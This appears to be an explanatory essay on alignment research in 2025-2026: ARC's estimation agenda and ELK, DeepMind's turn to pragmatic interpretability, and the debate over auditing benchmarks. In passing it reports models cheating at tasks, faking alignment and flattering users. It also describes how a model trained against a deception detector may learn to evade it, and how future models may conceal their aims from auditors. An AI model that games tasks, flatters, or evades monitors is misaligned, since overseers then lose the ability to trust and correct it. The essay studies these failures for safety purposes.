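In January 2026 ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small trained models, as a challenge to itself and to researchers in ambitious interpretability. Some of the models take a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest. The table lists the three models that ARC discusses in detail.

| Weights | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | How well ARC understands the model |
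|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Fully |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less fully |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Only in part |

ARC considers such a model explained when it can estimate the model's accuracy mechanistically. For the smallest model, its researchers divided the possible inputs into six regions. The model is linear within each region, so they could check the regions one by one and work out the error rate from the weights. Under ARC's surprise accounting, the explanation comes to about 40 bits, which plausibly matches the amount of optimisation used to choose the weights. ARC uses that match as its standard for full understanding.

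The number of regions grows exponentially as a network gets deeper, so the researchers could not explain the largest of the three models in the same way. Instead, they worked out roughly what five of its 16 hidden neurons compute. For example, one tracks the largest number so far, and others track the largest number with one item left out. They used this idea to hand-build a network that solves the task with 99 per cent accuracy. But they could not match most of the trained model's neurons to those in their own network, or estimate the trained model's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does.

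ARC counted five explained neurons and a working imitation as a failure, though they might pass for an explanation under a looser standard. Its goal can therefore clearly fail on a particular model. ARC said that matching sampling on this model would be a major research breakthrough.

### What ARC admits is missing

In ARC's 2026 account of its agenda, Michael Winer describes a longer plan that depends on such estimators. Developers would watch a model's training for new structure, add each discovery to the explanation, estimate the probability of a catastrophe and train the model to lower it. Winer writes for himself and not for the organisation. His account says openly how much of the plan is missing:

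- *Structure in trained networks.* ARC has no general way to describe structure or use it in an estimator, and does not fully understand a single non-trivial example. Winer writes that continued failure here would be "a huge red flag".
- *Real data.* ARC has spent very little time on inputs from the real world, such as the questions that people ask a chatbot. Winer thinks it now has well-defined technical questions to work on.
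- *The behaviour to reward.* The plan needs a mathematical function that scores a model's outputs or their effects on the world. Winer considers this the most neglected part of the agenda.
- *Anomaly detection.* Nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined conjecture. Winer can't say how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, though many of his colleagues remain optimistic.

Winer lists anomaly detection, ARC's main approach to ELK in 2022, as an optional part of the plan. He gives no evidence that it is impossible, but after four years no one has stated it precisely enough to test.

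The plan also requires access to a model's training from the start. Most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what the program does. If someone scrambled a model's weights this way, studying the finished model would not reveal its structure, so ARC wants to record the structure as it forms. Matolcsi had pointed out that a developer might keep retraining an old model whose early training ARC never saw. He thought this could make the plan fail unless the developer agreed to train a new model from scratch.

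### Christiano's case for a backup plan

Paul Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in the summer of 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) presents the agenda as a backup in case other methods fail. He guesses there is a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods for aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

Christiano's argument depends on those methods failing together. Researchers can adjust training to try to teach a model good behaviour, but very capable models might still learn to do whatever training rewards. Monitoring a model stops working once people can't recognise harmful behaviour even when someone points it out. Better tests may reveal these problems without fixing them. If the methods did fail together, he thinks researchers would have months or years to find something new, during a period of great confusion,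 so they should start now.

One reader objected that no current method has a real chance of working on superhuman systems, which would make a backup even more urgent than Christiano claims. The case for a backup is weaker if existing methods could work but developers will apply them badly, because more people should then work on applying them well. Christiano thinks this is fairly likely and called it one of the main arguments against joining a project like ARC.

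ARC's success depends on two assumptions. Christiano thinks the first, that everything a computer does has a good explanation, is very likely true. He gives less than even odds to the second, that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour in the first place. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers obsolete. Including smaller benefits, he estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent.

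These figures are personal judgements, and nobody can check the 10 per cent. Christiano's other forecast is easier to check. He sees a significant probability that, if the bet fails, ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months, or by about the summer of 2027. He also said in the discussion that ARC is prepared to give up on a method that does not scale as well as training does. But he did not name a network or date that would settle the question, so readers will have to trust ARC to recognise a failure.

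### Results since the summer

By late September 2026, ARC's list of posts showed no estimator that matched sampling on trained networks in general. In the discussion of his return, Christiano said that explaining the *AlgZoo* models would still be a huge milestone. One reader claimed in a reply to have calculated the 432-weight model's accuracy exactly, but other readers could not check this because the code was private.

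ARC has also opened the problem of random networks to outsiders. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates. The contest page from AIcrowd, which runs the competition with ARC, says that ARC's published methods break down as networks get deeper. It describes methods for trained networks as the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

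*A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations* (2026), by a contestant who uses the name skibidi toilet, describes an entry for networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. The budget of 2.72 × 10¹¹ operations is enough to run such a network about 65,000 times. Cubature estimates an average from a function's values at carefully chosen points. Such a method may be very accurate, but it relies on the network's behaviour on a selection of inputs, which ARC wants to avoid. A contest that scores only accuracy and the amount of computation does not test whether a method is mechanistic, so a winning entry might not advance ARC's plan.

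### Would success lead back to ELK?

Christiano defines ARC's most ambitious goals as efficiently finding explanations for trained models, extending them to models that learned from real data, and using them to answer questions that sampling cannot. Achieving these goals would still not fully solve ELK.

The diamond's owner could use such an estimator to ask how likely an inspector who opened the room and tested the stone would be to find a fake. If the AI system let a thief swap the diamond, this probability should rise sharply even though the camera still showed a diamond, so the owner would not need an honest reporter. In the discussion, Christiano gave a similar example, in which developers ask how likely an investigation would be to find something horribly wrong. He thinks answers to such questions would provide most of what ARC wants.

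But the owner would still be asking what an inspector would conclude. If the fake could fool any inspector, the estimator would correctly predict that the inspection would find nothing wrong. ARC's 2021 report raised the same objection to a reporter that imitates the most careful possible human observer.

To avoid it, the owner has to ask about the diamond itself. Christiano hopes to define the diamond's presence as the property that causes the usual observations, but he says his ideas for doing this are far from complete. Anomaly detection was an earlier attempt to use the causes of observations in this way, and it is the part of the plan that Winer could not explain.

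ARC could still reduce the danger without solving this problem. If a deceptive model's takeover would be obvious once it happened, developers would only need to estimate the probability of a takeover beforehand and train the model to lower that probability. This would leave the cases in which even a thorough investigation could not reveal what the AI system had done. ARC originally posed ELK for these cases.

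## December 2025 onwards: the argument over learning and giving up

When Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks, other researchers began to argue about whether the team had learned from its disappointments or lost its ambition. The argument soon spread to the rest of alignment research and continued into 2026.

### Was full understanding the goal or a means?

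In the announcement, Google DeepMind's researchers asked, "Aren't You Just Giving Up?" and began their answer with "Maybe?" They wrote that they were giving up in a strictly technical sense, but that their actual goal was for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to go well, and they thought the new approach was a more promising way to achieve that. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda similarly presented the change as his team's attempt to have more impact.

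The best argument for this answer is that the team's earlier work had drifted from its goal. The researchers had always hoped that reverse-engineering would make AGI safer, but they wrote that in practice they had focused on working towards a deep, general understanding of networks. If so, the change brought their daily work back into line with that goal.

Another possible explanation is that the team changed course to prove its commercial value to Google, since a company can use a probe that blocks harmful requests much sooner than a complete account of a network. The researchers denied this, saying they had a lot of autonomy and that people outside AI companies, including Stephen Casper and Jacob Steinhardt, had argued for much the same approach. They also distinguished their work from applied interpretability, whose objective is a present-day use, such as monitoring for misuse. Outsiders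 can't check how much autonomy the team has, but Casper was already asking for practical tests in 2023, so the idea did not start with Google's needs.

Some people also feared that short deadlines would cut off the undirected research that produces the greatest discoveries. The team conceded this might be true, but thought the hard part was telling which ideas deserved years of work.

David Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, answered Nanda with a story about glass. In 1600 the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, were making very useful spectacles. In 1609 Galileo ground Murano glass into telescope lenses and showed the Venetian senators ships fifty miles away, and they doubled his salary. He then pointed the telescope at the sky, for no practical reason, and found the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that this was not idle curiosity, because Galileo had long been working on the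 great scientific questions of his time. Bau agreed and revised the text. The revised story is easier to reconcile with Nanda's advice, since Galileo already had an important question that his observations could help answer.

Bau also has a different end goal from Nanda's team. He thinks catching deceptive AI matters less than helping people keep understanding the world, and he wants to know what thinking is. Methods that made AI safe without explaining it would leave most of that work undone. The team's new goal serves only safety, whereas full understanding would have served Bau's aims as well.

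### Ngo's charge

Richard Ngo, who had defended basic interpretability research against Segerie, objected to how the team chose its projects. He argued that asking how a project will have an impact, or whether it will produce results within ten years, steers people away from important science. He gave the examples of Newton and Darwin, who could not have predicted how their theories would change the world.

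He then wrote that whole parts of the field were "not even aspiring to be the type of thing that could solve misalignment". His examples included capability tests, forecasts, alarming demonstrations and bills such as California's SB 1047. He thought most of the field was in effect trying to write a persuasive memo to politicians.

MIRI and Christiano at least knew what they were giving up, because they had tried to understand intelligence and knew what progress would feel like. Ngo feared that younger researchers would abandon the ambition to understand intelligence before learning that anyone had held it. The lack of a shared record of abandoned goals makes this more likely. Google DeepMind's announcement did name its old goal. One long-standing sceptic of interpretability remarked that "most people pivot quietly" and thanked Nanda for naming it.

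Others had already complained about the field's choice of problems. *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) compares most AI safety researchers to someone searching for lost keys under a streetlight, because they choose easy problems over ones that may decide whether humanity survives. A reader of Google DeepMind's post defended the habit, arguing that people should look under the streetlight first because they will find the keys faster if the keys are there.

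### Shah's reply and Ngo's narrower claim

Rohin Shah, whom Nanda's team credited with being right about many of these points long before it was, replied that some people believe modest improvements can greatly reduce the risk. He thought the vast majority of progress happens that way. He said chain-of-thought monitoring, AI control and the interpretability of reasoning models could each prevent a catastrophe and in that sense solve misalignment, though perhaps nobody could know this in advance.

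Ngo replied that he had conflated two complaints. One was about people who no longer try to make models more aligned and whose work mainly affects politics. The other was about people who do try, but through engineering instead of science. His own examples were of political work, while Shah's were of engineering. Ngo wanted more science, meaning work that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence and whose success people could recognise in advance.

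He also softened several claims. He changed "almost the entire field" to "most of the field", and said pragmatic interpretability was significantly more principled than his other examples. He still worried that it might drift from fixing models towards producing evidence to convince politicians and company leaders. He said he should have written something like "given up on tackling the most fundamental aspects of the problem", rather than that everyone had "given up". He denied believing that everyone would die without a deep theory of intelligence, and put the probability of doom below 50 per cent.

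Ngo thinks people's contributions are robustly positive only if they are attempting something principled. He named agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability as roughly the only two parts of AI safety that seemed robustly good to him. MIRI had parted with its agent foundations team in 2024, and Google DeepMind had now moved away from the most ambitious form of mechanistic interpretability.

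### Gao's evidence that the old goal is still alive

Four days after the announcement, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), speaking for himself rather than for OpenAI's interpretability team. His main evidence was his team's work on sparse circuits. In an ordinary language model, each neuron connects to many others, so even a simple behaviour can involve many interacting parts. Gao's team trains new models in which nearly all the connections are zero, then isolates the few parts a model needs for a particular task.

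Gao compared the results with the 2022 study of how GPT-2 small completes a sentence with "Mary" instead of "John". The circuit in that study contains over two dozen attention heads, which move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit has more than 1,500 in total. The study did not try to explain the layers of neurons between the heads. Gao reported that his team could explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. A person could often fully understand one of these circuits in a day.

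Gao's team also used a slightly stricter test of whether a circuit explains a behaviour. In such tests, researchers fix every part of the model outside the circuit at its average activation and check that the model can still do the task. If they average over sentences like those in the task, the fixed parts still carry some information about the kind of sentence to expect, which may help the circuit. The team averaged over all the kinds of text in the training data, which removes most of that help.

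These results come from models that researchers built to be readable rather than models that people use. Gao guessed that his team could extend the method to existing models. He acknowledged that neurons picked at random from a sparse model are generally much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits, and that the method cannot itself scale to leading models. He hoped it would lead to a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, and that researchers would learn from it how to do the same for GPT-2, though he wrote that full understanding might not even be possible.

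He also argued that ambitious work has good measures of progress. In one demanding test, researchers write an explanation of when each feature is active, use the explanations to predict the activations, and replace the model's real values with the predictions. If the explanations are right, the model should work as well as before. According to Gao, every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest tests researchers can devise, so they have to use weaker ones. He saw this as room for improvement, though he admitted that few people want to publish a paper when a harder test makes its results look no more impressive than the last paper's. Failure would therefore be easier to recognize with his version of the goal than with Olah's, but he set no date for reaching it.

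### Is partial understanding enough?

Gao compared full understanding to a debugger. Programmers often look for a fault by making a program print a few values as it runs, but each run gives them only a little information, and they can easily form a wrong picture. With a debugger they can inspect the program directly, and may suddenly notice several false assumptions. Gao thought full understanding would help most when different explanations predict the same behaviour, such as when it is unclear whether a model is scheming.

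His other argument was that people who don't know why a fix works can't tell when it will stop working. AGI will probably be very different from current models, so he wanted knowledge that would carry over.

One commenter asked what full understanding would mean and considered three answers:

- *One person can answer any question about the model.* This is out of reach, because the model contains more detail than a person can hold.
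- *The person can take as long as necessary over each question.* They would still have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns the answer, which again requires all the detail.
- *A good but fallible argument is enough.* This is more realistic, though still hard in practice, but the commenter saw little reason to call it ambitious instead of pragmatic.

ARC tries to avoid the first two problems by having a program read the explanation, but Gao wants people to understand the network. The commenter still liked most of the ambitious projects and thought many of them were more likely than other work to apply to very different AI systems.

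Another commenter gave a reason why partial understanding might stop being useful. Suppose developers have a detector for deceptive thoughts and train a model until the detector finds none. The model may have become honest, or it may have learned to deceive in a way the detector misses. Developers can slow this down by using the detector only to compare methods and never in training, but choosing methods this way still favours models that evade the detector. If developers understood the network more fully, they might find the cause of the deception and correct it.

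In May 2026, Yogesh argued in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that the combined approach could fail in both of its aims. Researchers can ask whether they learned something real about a model, or whether they improved some measure of safety. Yogesh expected the second question to crowd out the first. Researchers would then put extra effort into working with a model's internals while competing against simpler methods that don't require it.

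Yogesh's example was natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced that month to translate a model's activations into readable text. Anthropic warned that nobody can tell which part of an activation produced a given description, and that the text may describe something that is not there. An auditor might wrongly conclude from it that a model suspects it is being tested. Google DeepMind's procedure offers some protection because it requires researchers to confirm such a finding by predicting how an intervention will change the model's behaviour.

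So far, partial understanding has the better practical record, and its main success is the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Full understanding has hardly any practical record, because nobody has achieved it for a model of practical use. ARC could not fully explain a network with 432 weights, far fewer than the roughly 117 million in GPT-1. However, ARC's standard for full understanding is stricter than Gao's, and ARC did not train its network to be readable.

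Google DeepMind's researchers said they would welcome a very complex method if it verifiably worked on an important task. They should therefore change their minds if sparse circuits revealed a serious fault that simpler methods missed. Gao did not say what would change his mind, but failing to produce the interpretable GPT-1 would be an obvious reason to change it. One of his supporters wanted to call an agenda promising if it could produce useful results with ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. That standard would protect slow research from being judged too early, but it could also delay any judgement until the mid-2030s.

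### Does success have to be knowable in advance?

Ngo once did not care whether people could know in advance that an alignment method would work, but he changed his mind. He argued that without that knowledge, safety depends on "getting lucky". He added that trying to get lucky is risky, because engineering work can also make the situation worse.

Shah agreed that it could. He gave any part of the field, including the scientific part, at least a 10 per cent chance of doing harm. But he expected engineering work as a whole to reduce the risk substantially, and he found it odd that someone could doubt this and still put the probability of doom below 50 per cent.

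His reasoning relied on a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, steep in the middle and nearly flat at the ends. If the chance of a good outcome rises along such a curve as people become better prepared, an improvement that raises a 50 per cent chance to 62 per cent would raise a 1 per cent chance to only 1.6 per cent. People who think the world has a fair chance should therefore expect ordinary improvements to matter a great deal.

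Shah acknowledged exceptions. The outcome might already be nearly settled, with a 70 per cent chance of going well and a 30 per cent chance of going badly almost whatever people do. Or people might be almost unable to tell which measures are improvements. Shah thought such views unusual, but the second is close to Ngo's earlier statement that he could not classify capability tests or most governance work as good or bad.

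Ngo developed this view in *What just happened?* (2026), a history of the field. He argues that "pragmatic alignment" helped the three leading AGI companies push towards AGI in the name of safety, and that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning as a result. He thinks some strategies are likely to repeat past mistakes, including building automated alignment researchers, which was OpenAI's plan in 2023. If he is right, some work that alignment researchers counted as progress increased the danger.

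A reply, *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026), accepts his point about automated researchers but disputes some of his other points. It attributes the early failure to persuade AI developers partly to a lack of experiments. The missing evidence came later, when language models cheated at tasks and pretended to be aligned. If the reply is right, experiments provided persuasive evidence that theory alone had not.

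The reply also describes a case in which Ngo's demand would be hard to avoid. If alignment is difficult enough, the most important evidence will appear only in experiments that could themselves cause a catastrophe, so everyone able to start one would have to know the danger beforehand. If alignment is easier, developers could learn from failures and correct them. How much people need to know in advance therefore depends on how hard alignment is, which is also in dispute.

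Both Shah and Ngo can find support in history, Shah in many small improvements and Ngo in Newton and Darwin. But most of the people behind these examples worked on problems where humanity could survive a mistake. One commenter asked Ngo whether open-ended curiosity had not created the danger by driving most of the progress in AI. Ngo replied that deep learning researchers had stopped trying to understand thinking for the time being so that they could improve measurable scores, though he conceded that it is easy to make history fit such a theory.

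A careful estimate of how much safety research has sped up AI development, and how much it has reduced the risk, would be directly relevant to the dispute. Some people already think the practical work is sufficient. Transformer reported that Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had commented on a draft of Gao's essay, left his AI safety job that December because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. Christiano also thinks existing methods will probably hold, but he wants an ambitious backup in case they don't. So a person can agree with Shah about engineering and still want to fund the kind of science Ngo prefers.

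### Do tests on today's models say anything about later ones?

Nanda's team relies on proxy tasks to keep researchers from fooling themselves. Sam Marks (2025) had proposed something similar for auditing that August in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*. He wrote that people who design neural networks have numbers to improve, but alignment researchers struggle to say what would count as progress. He suggested measuring how often an AI auditor succeeds on a standard set of test models, so that researchers could try to build tools that raise its success rate.

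For example, some researchers develop methods for comparing two versions of a model, and they often judge a method by whether the differences it finds look real. Marks wanted them to give the method to an auditor and measure whether it helped the auditor discover, say, that training on insecure code had made a model broadly misaligned.

Ngo called "numbers-go-up science" an oxymoron because great advances bring new concepts, and nobody could have specified in advance which problems in biology Darwin's theory would solve. He thought that if physicists after Galileo had picked a number to improve, they would have missed most of the later progress, because they would not have known which number mattered. He argued that a bad metric is worse than none because it misleads people. He even thought it was good that junior researchers were unsure what to work on, because the field really is confusing.

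Marks agreed that bad metrics are worse than none, but said Ngo had given no specific reason to think this one was bad. He also thought researchers could best prove an insight by solving a problem nobody else could. Atomic physicists did so in 1945, when they produced a bigger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible.

Two more sympathetic critics did discuss the metric itself. Fabien Roger expected a tool to find the fault in any one model either almost always or almost never, so he cared little about raising a success rate from 50 to 60 per cent. He thought most of the value lay in building good test models. Marks agreed that building them was the hard part. The first test model had taken the equivalent of 8 to 12 months of one person's full-time work, though he thought he could now build another in 1.5 to 3 months.

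Ryan Greenblatt's largest concern was that the test models would be unlike the dangerous ones. Current models are bad at concealing their aims, so auditors can often expose those aims by trying many provocations. Greenblatt did not expect this to work on the systems that worried him most. He also noted that a tool might help an AI auditor only by making up for that auditor's weaknesses, in which case it would be of little use to a human auditor.

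A reader of Google DeepMind's post gave an example of the same problem. Researchers can write the beginning of a model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and let the model finish it. The reader expected this technique to work less well as models grew smarter, and proposed testing it on models that had learned about it. A team member replied that artificial models suited narrow questions like this one, but doubted that open-ended exploration of them would reveal much about real models.

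Optimising the wrong metric can also spoil an experiment. Anthropic's steering experiment began with researchers wondering how Claude Sonnet 4.5 would behave if it thought it was in real use. Google DeepMind's researchers pointed out that it would have been a mistake to search for the steering that caused the most misbehaviour, because the experiment was meant to measure the misbehaviour rate. Jack Lindsey, whose team did the work, finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not particularly helpful during the research. The best-known success of pragmatic interpretability thus owed a good deal to the curiosity that Bau and Ngo were defending.

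In 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues published a benchmark of 56 models that made audits repeatable, as Marks had wanted. It also gave some support to Greenblatt's concern, because tools that helped with easier models hardly helped with the hardest group. If a tool's usefulness varies this much among today's test models, a high average score is weak evidence that it will work on future systems.

As a better check, Marks had suggested testing auditors on faults that arose in ordinary training, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cheating at tasks or the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o. Researchers would compare the auditors' findings with the faults that people discovered after release. Marks said it would be "pretty scary" if all the evidence of progress came from faults that researchers had planted.

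If the tools that did best on planted faults also did best on natural ones, and the tools' ranking held from one generation of models to the next, Greenblatt's worry would be less convincing. If the ranking kept changing, Marks would have reason to give up his metric. Neither result would fully answer Ngo, who thinks the most important advances will change what researchers want to measure.

Nanda's team accepts that some proxy tasks are not yet good enough to use. For example, the team considers it extremely important to detect deception in future models that may reason in lists of numbers instead of written text, but it knows too little about such models to study the problem productively. It thinks it is usually best in such cases to wait until AI has advanced far enough, which could leave researchers little time to find a solution before they need one.
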